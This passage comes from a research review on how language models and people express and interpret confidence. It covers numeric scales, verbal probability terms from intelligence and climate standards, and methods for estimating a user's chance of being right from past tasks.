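The researchers also raised the lower end of the scale to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence. This should have made 80 the midpoint, but the models kept their reports near the top. GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69 and Qwen3-30B's from 0.62 to 0.43. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports spanned little more than one point of the 40 available. Raising the lower end to only 20 had no significant effect.

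Unusual ranges also made the confidence reports worse. Lowering the top of the scale from 100 to 97 slightly reduced every model's efficiency, and on a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B put 21.2% of its reports clearly outside the permitted range. The models seem to use the everyday meaning of a number such as 90 even when the prompt redefines it. A developer who wants an unusual scale can more safely ask the model for its confidence on a familiar scale and convert the answer in software.

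These results measure only what the models report, not how well users understand it. A user may find "17 out of 20" harder to interpret than the equivalent "85%", but software can easily convert one to the other.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. Dai and Wang give Gemini an AUROC of 0.79 on the 0–100 scale, but more than two-thirds of its confidence reports were 100, and its accuracy on those was close to its overall accuracy of 78%. Even if the rest had been perfectly ordered, its AUROC could not have been much above 0.6. Differences between scales as small as 0.03 therefore need replication before developers rely on them.

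### How many levels, and where to cut

People seem to do best with fewer levels than models do. Dai and Wang cite research on questionnaires that puts the best number of levels for human respondents at five to seven, while the 0–20 scale has 21. The two parties can share a scale even if they report in different ways. For example, the AI could report from 0 to 20 and the user could choose among seven options. Software could then convert each report into a probability, using that party's past record, and show both on one scale.

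The common scale can be fairly coarse without much loss of accuracy. Suppose that the AI's and the user's correctness likelihoods each vary evenly between 50% and 100%, independently of each other. The user follows whoever has the higher level and tosses a coin when the levels are equal. If each level covers ten points, the two tie in one case out of five. Their correctness likelihoods differ by 3.3 points on average in those cases, so tossing a coin lowers accuracy by 1.7 points there and by 0.3 points overall. Levels of 25 points would lower overall accuracy by 2.1 points, and levels of five points by less than 0.1. By comparison, showing Gemini's 79% as 100% is an error of 21 points.

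The position of the cut points can matter more than their number. On a question with two possible answers, anyone whose chance of being right is below 50% should switch to the other answer, so the bottom half of the ten-level scale is hardly ever needed. At the top, "Almost certain" covers both 91% and 99.5%, but the first means 18 times as many errors as the second, and a doctor may need to know which applies. A separate level for 99.5% would take a lot of data to check, though, because 1,000 answers at that level would contain only about five errors.

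For each level to mean the same thing for the AI and the user, the cuts between levels have to be fixed probabilities that apply to both. Placing the cuts so that each level receives the same number of answers would spread out a model's clustered reports, but the cuts would then depend on the model and the questions. "High" might mean 92% for the AI and 75% for the user, so their stated levels would not be comparable when choosing between them.

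### When the model applies the scale itself

If a model picks its own level, the developer needs to know what that choice reflects. Kumaran and colleagues studied a related choice by testing whether models use their confidence when deciding to answer a question or decline. In a four-phase experiment, they gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

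In the first phase, the models had to answer every question, and the researchers recorded each answer's recalibrated token probability and the verbal level the model chose from the ten-level scale. In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It declined more often when its probability in the first phase had been low. This probability was about ten times as strong a predictor of whether it declined as the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%.

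The third phase tested cause and effect in Gemma. The researchers compared the model's internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then used the difference to push it towards higher or lower confidence while it processed new questions. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. They attributed about 67% of the effect to probability moving between the option to decline and the real answers.

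This is good evidence that the activations influence whether Gemma answers, but weaker evidence that they represent the chance of being right. The researchers had sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining, so the difference in activations may partly reflect a general readiness to answer.

In the fourth phase, the prompt told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which the researchers varied from 0 to 100%. Higher thresholds made the models decline more often. At a recalibrated confidence of 80%, a model that followed the instruction exactly would have switched from answering to declining at a threshold of 80%, but GPT-4o was already as likely to decline as to answer at about 46%, Gemma at about 54%, and DeepSeek at about 76%. Part of the gap may arise because the models were judging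 their own confidence, which need not equal the recalibrated probability.

A model given a prompt such as "write 'likely' if you are more than 60% sure" could run into the same difficulty and start using "likely" at a probability far from 60%. Software that compares a recalibrated probability with 60% applies that threshold exactly. Newer models may follow such instructions better than these four, but a developer would have to test that.

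The verbal levels from the first phase were also more than rounded versions of the token probabilities. The two were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict whether a model would decline even when the researchers accounted for the other. However, the verbal levels were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Developers can use them to help predict how a model will behave, but for a user deciding whom to rely on, the recalibrated probability was the better basis for a label in this experiment.

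### Differently worded prompts

A developer who changes a prompt also has to check whether the old correction still applies. In a small test, using only GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang tried two alternative prompts. Asking the model to act as a well-calibrated forecaster barely changed its metacognitive efficiency on the 0–100 scale, which was 0.93 instead of 0.94. Reversing the scale, so that 0 meant certainty, reduced it to 0.91. The 0–20 scale kept its 0.03 advantage over the 0–100 scale under both prompts.

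*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that kept each question the same but gave 11 models ten versions of the instruction to answer it, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The test compared the confidence attached to answers with the same meaning. Verbalized confidence varied very little, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point on science questions and two on PopQA, a set of factual questions. But it was inaccurate, with an ECE of 0.15 on the science questions and 0.61 on PopQA.

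Verbalized confidence also stayed nearly the same when the answer changed. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence gap between answers that differed in meaning with the gap between equivalent answers. For verbalized confidence, the first gap was only 3 points larger on the science questions and 7 points larger on PopQA. For P(True), it was 18 and 25 points larger.

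Some of this is appropriate, because two different wrong answers both deserve low confidence. But it may also mean that models partly rate the question instead of their answer to it. Xia and colleagues show with a simulation that standard measures can miss this. A score based only on how hard each question was had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A user can learn from such a score that a question is hard, but it doesn't help her choose between two answers to it.

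Changing the request for confidence itself can have larger effects, as it did in Meyer and colleagues' experiment. Kumaran and colleagues found an even stronger effect with thresholds. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o barely affected Gemma, which declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the most effective paraphrase for the main experiment.

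A correction such as "a report of 100 means 79%" is therefore specific to one model and one prompt. The developer should check it again after changing either one.

### Putting confidence into prose

A model can express its confidence within the answer, as in "This is probably Canberra," instead of attaching a label. The simplest way is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure, but this gives the developer little control over which phrase it uses. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Peiqi Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early alternative. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes Wang's method as representing each hedging word by a distribution of confidence values and replacing words whose confidence doesn't fit. Wang's method works on single words in a specialised field and doesn't account for how several cues in one sentence interact.

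Yeh and colleagues rate the whole statement, treating its confidence as a distribution of the probabilities that different readers might take from it. Two phrases could both suggest 75% on average, but readers might place the first between 70% and 80% and the second anywhere from 50% to 95%. The researchers describe each distribution with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. Its mean, *α*/(*α* + *β*), is the average perceived probability. The sum *α* + *β*, called the concentration, is higher when readers agree more.

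To build a dictionary of phrases, the researchers collected hedging expressions from three large language models and had another model insert them into statements that nobody can check. Three smaller models then each rated every statement three times for how confident it sounded. The researchers used these ratings to give each phrase its own Beta distribution.

The method then works as follows for each answer:

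1. It estimates a confidence distribution for the original answer, from its wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among repeated answers.
2. It corrects the mean with Platt scaling and leaves the concentration unchanged.
3. It finds the 30 phrases with the closest means and keeps the five whose whole distributions are most similar to the corrected one.
4. A language model rewrites the answer using these phrases as a guide.

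The concentration stays unchanged because there is no correct value to fit it to. Past answers show how often a statement was right, but not how much readers should agree about its wording.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three datasets. They fitted the correction on the first 30% of each dataset and evaluated it on the rest. Agreement among 20 repeated answers worked best as the starting signal. With it, the calibration error of the perceived confidence fell by 50% on MMLU, 59% on SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) and 45% on TruthfulQA. When they fitted the correction on one dataset and used it on another, the error still fell by 30% to 62%.

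The dictionary itself also helped. A comparison method gave the rewriting model the corrected distribution but let it choose its own words. Both methods preserved the content of the answers equally well, but the dictionary method was better calibrated, and its wording followed the corrected confidence more closely.

The same three small models that rated the phrases for the dictionary also judged the finished answers, so these gains measure how well the text matches those models' interpretation of it. The researchers checked the models' ratings against a benchmark with human annotations, but the main results don't show whether people interpret the phrases the same way.

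The researchers also report improvements on a new measure, Faithfulness Divergence. It has a different purpose from the faithfulness in Liu and colleagues' work, which compares stated confidence with the model's own consistency. This one measures how much a reader's belief would have to change on learning whether the answer was right. If *S* is the Beta distribution for a statement, the updated distribution *S*\* adds 1 to *α* for a right answer or 1 to *β* for a wrong one, and

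$$\mathrm{FD} = (\alpha + \beta)\cdot \mathrm{KL}(S^{*}\,\|\,S)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the updated distribution is from the original. For a phrase with *α* = 16 and *β* = 4, which readers take to mean 80% on average, the result is 0.12 if the answer is right and 1.90 if it is wrong. Lower values are better, so confident errors receive a heavy penalty.

The measure can reward too much hedging. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, the phrase above has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 1.90 = 0.48. A phrase that suggests 67%, with the same concentration, has a better expected score of 0.39, even though it understates the chance. The drop in calibration error is therefore the more reliable sign that the method works.

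Prose also makes it harder to share a scale, because two answers with the same probability can be worded differently when the rewriting model receives five candidate phrases. A user who wants to compare the AI's confidence with her own would have to judge whether "probably" and "in all likelihood" express the same level. A fixed label or number next to the text would avoid this problem.

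## Do people and language models read confidence words the same way?

A confidence label such as "likely" helps a user only if she interprets it as the same probability the system used it to express. Institutions that depend on such words have tried to standardize their meanings in tables. Without a table, people mostly agree on the order of the words but attach different numbers to them. Large language models interpret probability words in a way that is close to the average person's, but they are less reliable at choosing them.

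### Official vocabularies

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent (1964) recalls that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, while the head of the State Department's planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

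Kent and a colleague responded with a table of odds. For their first version, they started with 11 phrases and attached a number to each, but the phrases made finer distinctions than the evidence could support. For the second, they started with the numbers and set five levels between impossibility and certainty: "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take about 5), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probable" (75%, give or take 12) and "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6). Kent reserved "possible", without an adjective, for events whose odds the analysts could not estimate.

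He eventually gave up on getting the agencies to agree on this vocabulary. Some colleagues, whom he calls "poets", thought it gave language a false precision and argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning anyway. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions.

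US agencies later adopted a standard scale. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) better known as ICD 203, divides probability into seven bands and gives analysts two sets of terms for them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also uses seven terms. The table shows the first set of ICD 203 terms next to the IPCC's.

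| Term | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | – | above 99% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | – |
| Very likely | 80–95% | above 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | above 66% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | below 10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | – |
| Exceptionally unlikely | – | below 1% |

An event with a 60% probability is "likely" under ICD 203 but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. At 85%, it is "very likely" under ICD 203 but only "likely" on the IPCC scale. Meanings also differ within intelligence work. Kent lists "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain" (87–99%), while ICD 203 defines "highly probable" as 80–95%.

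The IPCC's terms also overlap, since "likely" covers everything above 66% and "very likely" everything above 90%. Strictly, "likely" only sets a minimum, so a user who is 80% sure can't tell from it whether the AI is more confident than she is. Non-overlapping bands, like those in ICD 203, suit a shared confidence scale better.

### Likelihood and strength of evidence

ICD 203 distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. This confidence depends on factors such as the quality and quantity of the sources. ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is very unlikely, when the writer meant only that the evidence is good.

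An AI's stated confidence is the probability that its answer is right. An intelligence analyst who sees "high confidence" next to the answer might instead take it as a statement about the evidence.

A single confidence scale cannot show both how likely an answer is to be right and how much evidence supports that estimate. Suppose two AI systems each state 80%, one because it was right in 8 of 10 similar cases and the other because it was right in 800 of 1,000. If the user has to choose an answer immediately, 80% is the best available estimate for either system. But if each system then gets five more cases wrong, the first system's record drops to 8 of 15, or 53%, while the second's is still about 80%. The amount of evidence therefore matters when the user is deciding whether to look for more information or how quickly to change their mind about a system.

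Adding a second rating solves this only if its levels also have fixed meanings. According to the US National Intelligence University, ICD 203 did not define its confidence levels, and analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. A developer could avoid the problem by showing how often the system was right in similar cases, such as "right in 8 of 10 similar cases".

### How people interpret the words

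*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 expressions of uncertainty on 94 people in the United States. Participants read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated how probable Maria thought this was, on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of five. They could not check the statements, so their own knowledge should have had little influence on their answers.

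The typical answers followed the expected order, with higher numbers for more confident expressions. But two randomly chosen answers to the same expression matched only about 18% of the time, and the most common answer made up only 28% of answers on average. Exact agreement is a strict test when answers are in five-point steps. By a less strict measure, a participant's average for an expression differed from the group's by about 9 points. Part of that difference is chance, because each participant rated an expression only twice, but 9 points is enough to move many probabilities across one of ICD 203's cut points.

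Readers broadly agree on what most confidence words mean but split over "possible", which some place near zero and others near 50%. This finding comes from a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies and 52 expressions, described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). Kent had already complained that people use "possible" both for anything short of impossible and for events with low odds. Readers also give less precise numbers for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones. Petridis and colleagues note that Wintle and colleagues (2019) confirmed this in a larger sample of the general population, whose interpretations of negative words were also less consistent with official guidelines.

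Publishing a table is not enough to fix these differences. In experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, lay readers of IPCC statements took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult its table. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (above 90%)", brought their interpretations closer to the official ones. Wintle and colleagues similarly found that, for ICD 203 terms, numbers in the sentence helped substantially, but a table that readers had to open did not. One likely reason is that people see no need to look up an ordinary word.

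### Translating between two vocabularies

Karelitz and Budescu (2004) proposed translating between two people's existing vocabularies instead of asking both to adopt the same table. Suppose a doctor says "likely" when she means about 60% and "very likely" when she means about 75%, while her patient understands "likely" as 75% and "very likely" as 90%. A translator with both vocabularies would change the doctor's "very likely" to "likely" for the patient.

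An AI system could do something similar by asking each user once what numbers she attaches to a few words. It could then show a recalibrated 75% as "likely" to one user and "very likely" to another. Neither would have to learn new definitions, but two colleagues discussing the same answer would see different words. The translation would also fail if a user's interpretation changed with the subject. Belem and colleagues cite evidence that people's interpretations do change, depending on how severe the event is and how they perceive the speaker.

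Translation only preserves what the speaker means, so an overconfident estimate stays overconfident.

### How language models interpret the words

Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same task as their human participants. Seven models matched the group's answers significantly better than individual participants did on average. Gemini agreed with a randomly chosen participant 25% of the time, while another participant did so 18% of the time. The models' answers also varied less than people's, which raises agreement if they settle on a typical human answer. Two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, did not reproduce the usual order of the expressions, and their averages were about 20 points away from people's.

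The models did worse when they knew whether a statement was true. The researchers used 60 statements based on easy trivia questions, half of them true and half false, and again asked what the speaker believed. The six best models gave answers that were 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, even though the speaker had used the same words. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People's answers shifted far less. A second test with 400 science statements found gaps of 6 to 17 points in every model except Gemma 2B.

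These models are from 2024, but the error would matter for any system that converts a user's words into a confidence level. If a user writes that a diagnosis is "probable" and the model disagrees with the diagnosis, it may record less confidence than she expressed. Language can matter too. *An evaluation of estimative uncertainty in large language models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English probability words but not all, and diverged further in Chinese contexts.

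Petridis and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions presented on their own. They asked each model ten times for the probability that an event "described by the word" would happen, and compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and came very close to the human values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

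The researchers also added up the averages for pairs of opposites. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their averages would add up to 100.

| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Average gap per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

The models read these words as slightly more probable than people do. The gap seemed to be about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the evidence for this is weak. The human averages come from studies done well before these models existed, so changes in how people use the words could explain part of the gap.

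Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers more consistent, but it did not bring them closer to people's. In several trials, it also led gpt-oss-20b to judge how likely the text of the prompt was to occur instead of what the word meant, and in one of them the model gave "almost certain" a value of 1%.

### How language models use the words

If a model interprets "unlikely" as 25% and its user interprets it as 20%, the model will write "unlikely" for a 25% chance and the user will understand 20%. Petridis and colleagues warn that this kind of mismatch could make a side effect seem less likely than the model estimates. But the warning assumes that models choose words the same way they interpret them.

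The researchers tested this by giving each model a number, asking for a matching word or phrase, and then asking separately what number that phrase meant. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 27 for Mistral 7B and 28 for Llama 3 8B. A model that answered 50 every time would be off by about 25 points on average, which is less than Mistral or Llama.

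Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, studied word choice in a more realistic task, where a language model explains another model's prediction. They gave nine models 100 simulated predictions, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities. For each prediction, the models had to choose one of the IPCC's seven terms to describe the likelihood, and one of seven terms from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain" to describe how uncertain the prediction was. The researchers varied the scenario, from floods and cancer to restaurant recommendations, and repeated each test ten times at each of ten temperature settings, which control the randomness of a model's output.

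GPT-5.4 always chose the same term for the same input. On average, its terms were 8 points from the midpoints of published reference ranges, with almost no bias in either direction. Most other models were off by 24 to 41 points, and all the models tended to overstate the likelihood. The reference ranges came from experts and the IPCC, so the test does not measure how ordinary users would understand the terms.

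This overstatement is the opposite of the error that Petridis and colleagues warn about. The difference between the two tasks, combined with the choice of models, probably explains this. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues mostly tested small models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, whose interpretation of words hardly matched their choice of words in the other study. Such a model can read a word as too probable and still choose words that are too strong. Both studies tested GPT-5.4, which did well at both tasks, with an average error of 5 points when it converted a number into a phrase and back.

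The models were much worse at describing uncertainty than likelihood. The researchers scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its terms followed the order of the underlying values, with a penalty for terms it never used. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. Giving the models the relevant summary figures instead of the 100 samples did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than working out the numbers.

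But the test may have been too harsh. For a predicted probability of around 55%, the standard deviation of the samples was only about 7 points in the least certain case and 1.6 points in the most certain. A careful human writer might also call all of these predictions "somewhat certain" and never use "completely uncertain". When the researchers scored the same answers by the variance of the predictions, GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose to 0.57.

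### When a well-understood word is still misleading

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gaps between models and people. The researchers compiled human values for 115 expressions from four earlier works, averaging 336 ratings per expression, and compared them with values fitted to GPT-4o's answers to science questions.

| Expression | Human value | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
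|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| Almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| Very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| Likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

The low score for "likely" in the study by Duan and colleagues means that GPT-4o tended to use the word in answers that were wrong, not that it interprets the word as "impossible". The study never asked the model what the words meant. Its method gives each expression a score, averages the scores within an answer, and adjusts them until they best predict which answers are right. In the experiment by Belem and colleagues, GPT-4o's interpretations of the words were within 6 points of people's on average.

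The scores may be unreliable even as measures of accuracy. An expression that appears in only a few answers can get an extreme score by chance, although the method reduces this risk by pulling the scores of similarly worded expressions closer together. In the published comparison, the lowest score is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and several expressions share the same value. This suggests the researchers may have rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, in which case a score of 0.355 would not be a probability of being right.

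A model's confidence words can mislead even a user who interprets them exactly as most people do. On a set of school maths problems, scoring GPT-4o's wording with the human values gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. Answers that sounded more confident to people were somewhat less likely to be right. Using fitted scores instead raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

Developers can correct poorly calibrated confidence words in the same way as any other confidence signal. Across two sets of maths problems and one of medical questions, isotonic regression reduced the expected calibration error of GPT-4o's fitted scores from 0.131 to 0.028. Scores fitted to one model partly carried over to others, separating right from wrong answers on the science questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.72. A developer can therefore start with another model's scores but should refit them.

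### Choosing words, numbers or both

A user who has to choose between her own answer and the AI's should see a number with a word beside it. If the AI's chance of being right is 79% and hers is 75%, both are "likely" under ICD 203, so only the numbers show which is higher. Software should use the number to look up the word, because many models choose words that are too strong. It is also safer to state the chance of being right in positive terms and to avoid "possible".

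Cerda-Mardini and colleagues note that people who find probabilities difficult often misinterpret numbers, while words are easier to grasp but mean different things to different people. Showing both gives these readers a label they can understand and limits how much their interpretations vary. People who work with probabilities regularly can manage with numbers alone. Numbers are also better when one program passes confidence to another, because a language model that receives "probably" may interpret the word to fit its own probability estimate.

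Words alone are enough when the exact confidence level would not change the decision, as in a note that an answer needs checking. If confidence has to be expressed in prose, the developer should choose phrases using data from human readers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) does this with a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions. The phrase dictionary by Yeh and colleagues instead relies on ratings from three smaller language models. Several small models have done poorly on these words, which is a reason to check the dictionary with people.

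The same advice applies when the user reports her own confidence. It is best to let her enter it as a number. If she prefers words, the software should convert them to numbers using either a fixed table that she can see or values she gave earlier.

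## How can a user's chance of being right be estimated from past tasks?

A shared confidence scale requires an estimate of the user's chance of being right as well as the AI's. The user's chance has to be estimated from other tasks they have already done. A developer can't measure it by asking the user the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree, because the user would remember their earlier answers.

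### Counting right answers

The simplest estimate is the share of similar past tasks that the user got right. If she got 7 out of 10 right, that share is 70%, but ten answers are a small sample. A common correction starts from a prior, which is an assumption about her accuracy before any answers are in. A uniform prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With *k* right answers out of *n*, the estimate is then

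$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{8}{12} \approx 0.67$$

and there is a 95% probability that her true accuracy lies between about 0.39 and 0.89. On the ten-level verbal scale in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, that range touches six levels, from "Unlikely" to "Highly likely".

A range this wide can make it hard to tell whether the user or the AI is more likely to be right. If the AI's calibrated confidence is 75%, the user's estimated accuracy of 67% is lower, but there is still about a 29% chance that her true accuracy is above 75%. With 70 right out of 100, the range narrows to 60–78%.

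A uniform prior is also a poor choice for questions with two possible answers, where guessing is right about half the time. Other people's results are a better starting point. In a pilot study by Ma and colleagues, people who predicted incomes without an AI were right about 70% of the time. A developer could count this as ten earlier answers, seven of them right. A new user's estimate would then start at 70% and rise to 80% (16 out of 20) if she got 9 of her first 10 profiles right.

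It is hard to decide which past tasks count as similar. Suppose a lender judges 90% of salaried applicants correctly and 60% of self-employed ones. If she has seen equal numbers of both, her overall record is 75%, which is too low for salaried applicants and too high for self-employed ones. Separate records would fix this, but each would contain only half of her past decisions.

### Predicting answers the user never gave

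Ma and colleagues wanted an estimate for each individual profile. A user who has judged 20 profiles has probably seen very few that resemble the next one, so they model how she decides and use the model to predict her answers to other profiles. The method has four steps:

1. The user judges 20 profiles without help from the AI and without learning whether she was right. Each profile gives a person's age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours.
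2. Software fits a decision tree to her answers. A decision tree is a series of simple tests, such as whether the person has more than 12 years of education, that ends in an answer. Since the software fits the tree to what she answered and not to the correct answers, the tree can reproduce her mistakes.
3. The interface shows her the tree as a set of if-then rules, which she can change, delete or add to. A button shows how many of her past answers conflict with a rule.
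4. For each new profile, the software finds the 10 most similar profiles with known incomes, applies her rules to them and checks how many of the predicted answers are right.

The roughly 34,000 known profiles come from the AI's training data, so the software can usually find closer matches among them than among her own 20 decisions.

The researchers chose rules over a tree diagram after testing both with 20 people. Seven of the ten who edited a tree said it did not match how they decided. One explained that he sometimes looked at age first and sometimes at education.

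In the last step, closer profiles count for more. If *d* is the distance between a known profile and the new one, the known profile gets the weight

$$w = \frac{2}{2 + d}$$

and the method treats the remaining share, 1 − *w*, as a guess with a 50% chance of being right. An identical profile has a weight of 1. At a distance of 2, the weight is one half. The user's estimated correctness likelihood is the average over the ten profiles:

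$$\mathrm{CL} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\bigl[w_i c_i + (1 - w_i)\cdot 0.5\bigr]$$

where *c* is 1 if the predicted answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose eight of the ten profiles are at distance 1 and two are at distance 2.

| Profiles | Distance | Weight | Predicted answer | Contribution of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.67 | right | 0.83 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | wrong | 0.17 | 0.33 |
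| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The total is 6.33, so the estimate is 0.63. Her rules gave the right answer for seven of the ten profiles (70%), and the allowance for distance lowered the estimate to 63%.

Using ten profiles is a compromise, since more would include less similar profiles and fewer would make the estimate unstable. Ma and colleagues based the 2 in the formula on the median distance between profiles and say other values may work better.

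The allowance for distance makes sense when little is known, but it also caps the estimate. If all ten profiles were at distance 2 and the rules got every one right, the estimate would be only 75%. A user who is right 90% of the time on such profiles would then appear less reliable than an AI with a calibrated confidence of 80%. A developer should therefore recalibrate the estimate against users' actual accuracy, as with a model's token probabilities, before comparing it with the AI's confidence.

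### How accurate the estimates were

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 30 people recruited online. After editing their rules, the participants judged another 20 profiles, again without the AI. The correlation between each person's average estimate and their actual accuracy was 0.482, so the estimates accounted for about 23% of the differences in accuracy between people. With only 30 participants, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.15 and 0.72. The correlation was low partly because accuracy on 20 profiles is a rough measure of someone's ability.

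Like AUROC, a correlation does not measure whether the estimates are too high or too low overall. If they were all ten points too low, the correlation would be the same, but the AI would wrongly appear more likely to be right than the user in many comparisons.

The second test was closer to the choice a user actually makes. It included only profiles where either the participant or the AI was right, but not both, and measured how often the method gave the higher estimate to the party that was right. The method did so in 76.4% of these cases. A rule based only on the AI's confidence, which favoured the AI whenever its confidence was above 70%, picked the right party in 66.7%, a statistically significant difference.

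The practical value of these estimates depends on how often only one of the two, the user or the AI, is right. If each is right 70% of the time and they err independently, this happens in 42% of cases. Assigning 9.7% more of those cases to whichever is right would raise overall accuracy by about 4 points. People and AI often fail on the same profiles, which reduces the possible gain. A later experiment with 293 participants tested whether people who receive these estimates make better decisions.

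The study also does not show how much the decision tree adds. Ma and colleagues compared their method with the AI's confidence, but not with each participant's score on the first 20 profiles. The system could have used that score to identify which participants were strong overall, though not which profiles they found hard.

The editing step seems to have contributed little. The automatically fitted trees predicted 77.5% of the participants' later answers, and the edited rules predicted 80.7%, a difference that was not significant. Even with the edited rules, about one in five predicted answers is wrong, which can distort the estimate of a user's chance of being right. If these errors were equally common on profiles that the user gets right and wrong, someone who is right 90% of the time would appear to be right only about 74% of the time.

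Ma and colleagues based the estimate on people's behaviour. Asking people how sure they felt would have been much easier, but a small study by the same team showed no significant relationship between participants' stated confidence and their accuracy.

### Separating skill from difficulty

Two users can both get 7 out of 10 right when one of them had much harder questions. Item response theory, which test designers use to score exams, handles this by giving each person an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* on the same numerical scale. In its simplest form,

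$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. A user's success on easy questions is therefore weaker evidence that they will get a hard one right. For questions with two options, the formula needs an extra term because guessing keeps the chance from falling much below 50%.

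Item response models usually assume that ability stays the same throughout the test. Knowledge tracing drops this assumption and tracks a student's knowledge over time to predict future answers. In a classic version, the student either knows a skill or doesn't, and the model updates the probability that she knows it after each answer. Suppose this probability starts at 50%. A student who knows the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, one who doesn't guesses correctly 20% of the time, and each exercise gives a student who lacks the skill a 10% chance of learning it. The model initially predicts a 55% chance of a right answer. One right answer raises the prediction for the next question to 79%, and one wrong answer lowers it to 34%.

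These predictions react quickly because the model assumes that every question tests the same skill equally well. *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026) illustrates the problem with this assumption. In its example, a student whose estimated knowledge is 0.64 fails when question difficulty rises from 0.62 to 0.72. A model that tracks only her knowledge would have overestimated her chance of success.

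Language models make it possible to apply knowledge tracing to tutoring conversations. *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs* (Scarlatos and Baker, 2024) uses a language model to label which skills each tutor question required and whether the student answered correctly, and compares the labels with those of human experts. Its method, LLMKT, estimates the student's knowledge of each skill and combines the estimates to predict whether her next answer will be correct. According to *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025), LLMKT's predictions reach an AUROC of 0.76 on a set of maths dialogues. A developer would still have to check the predictions' calibration.

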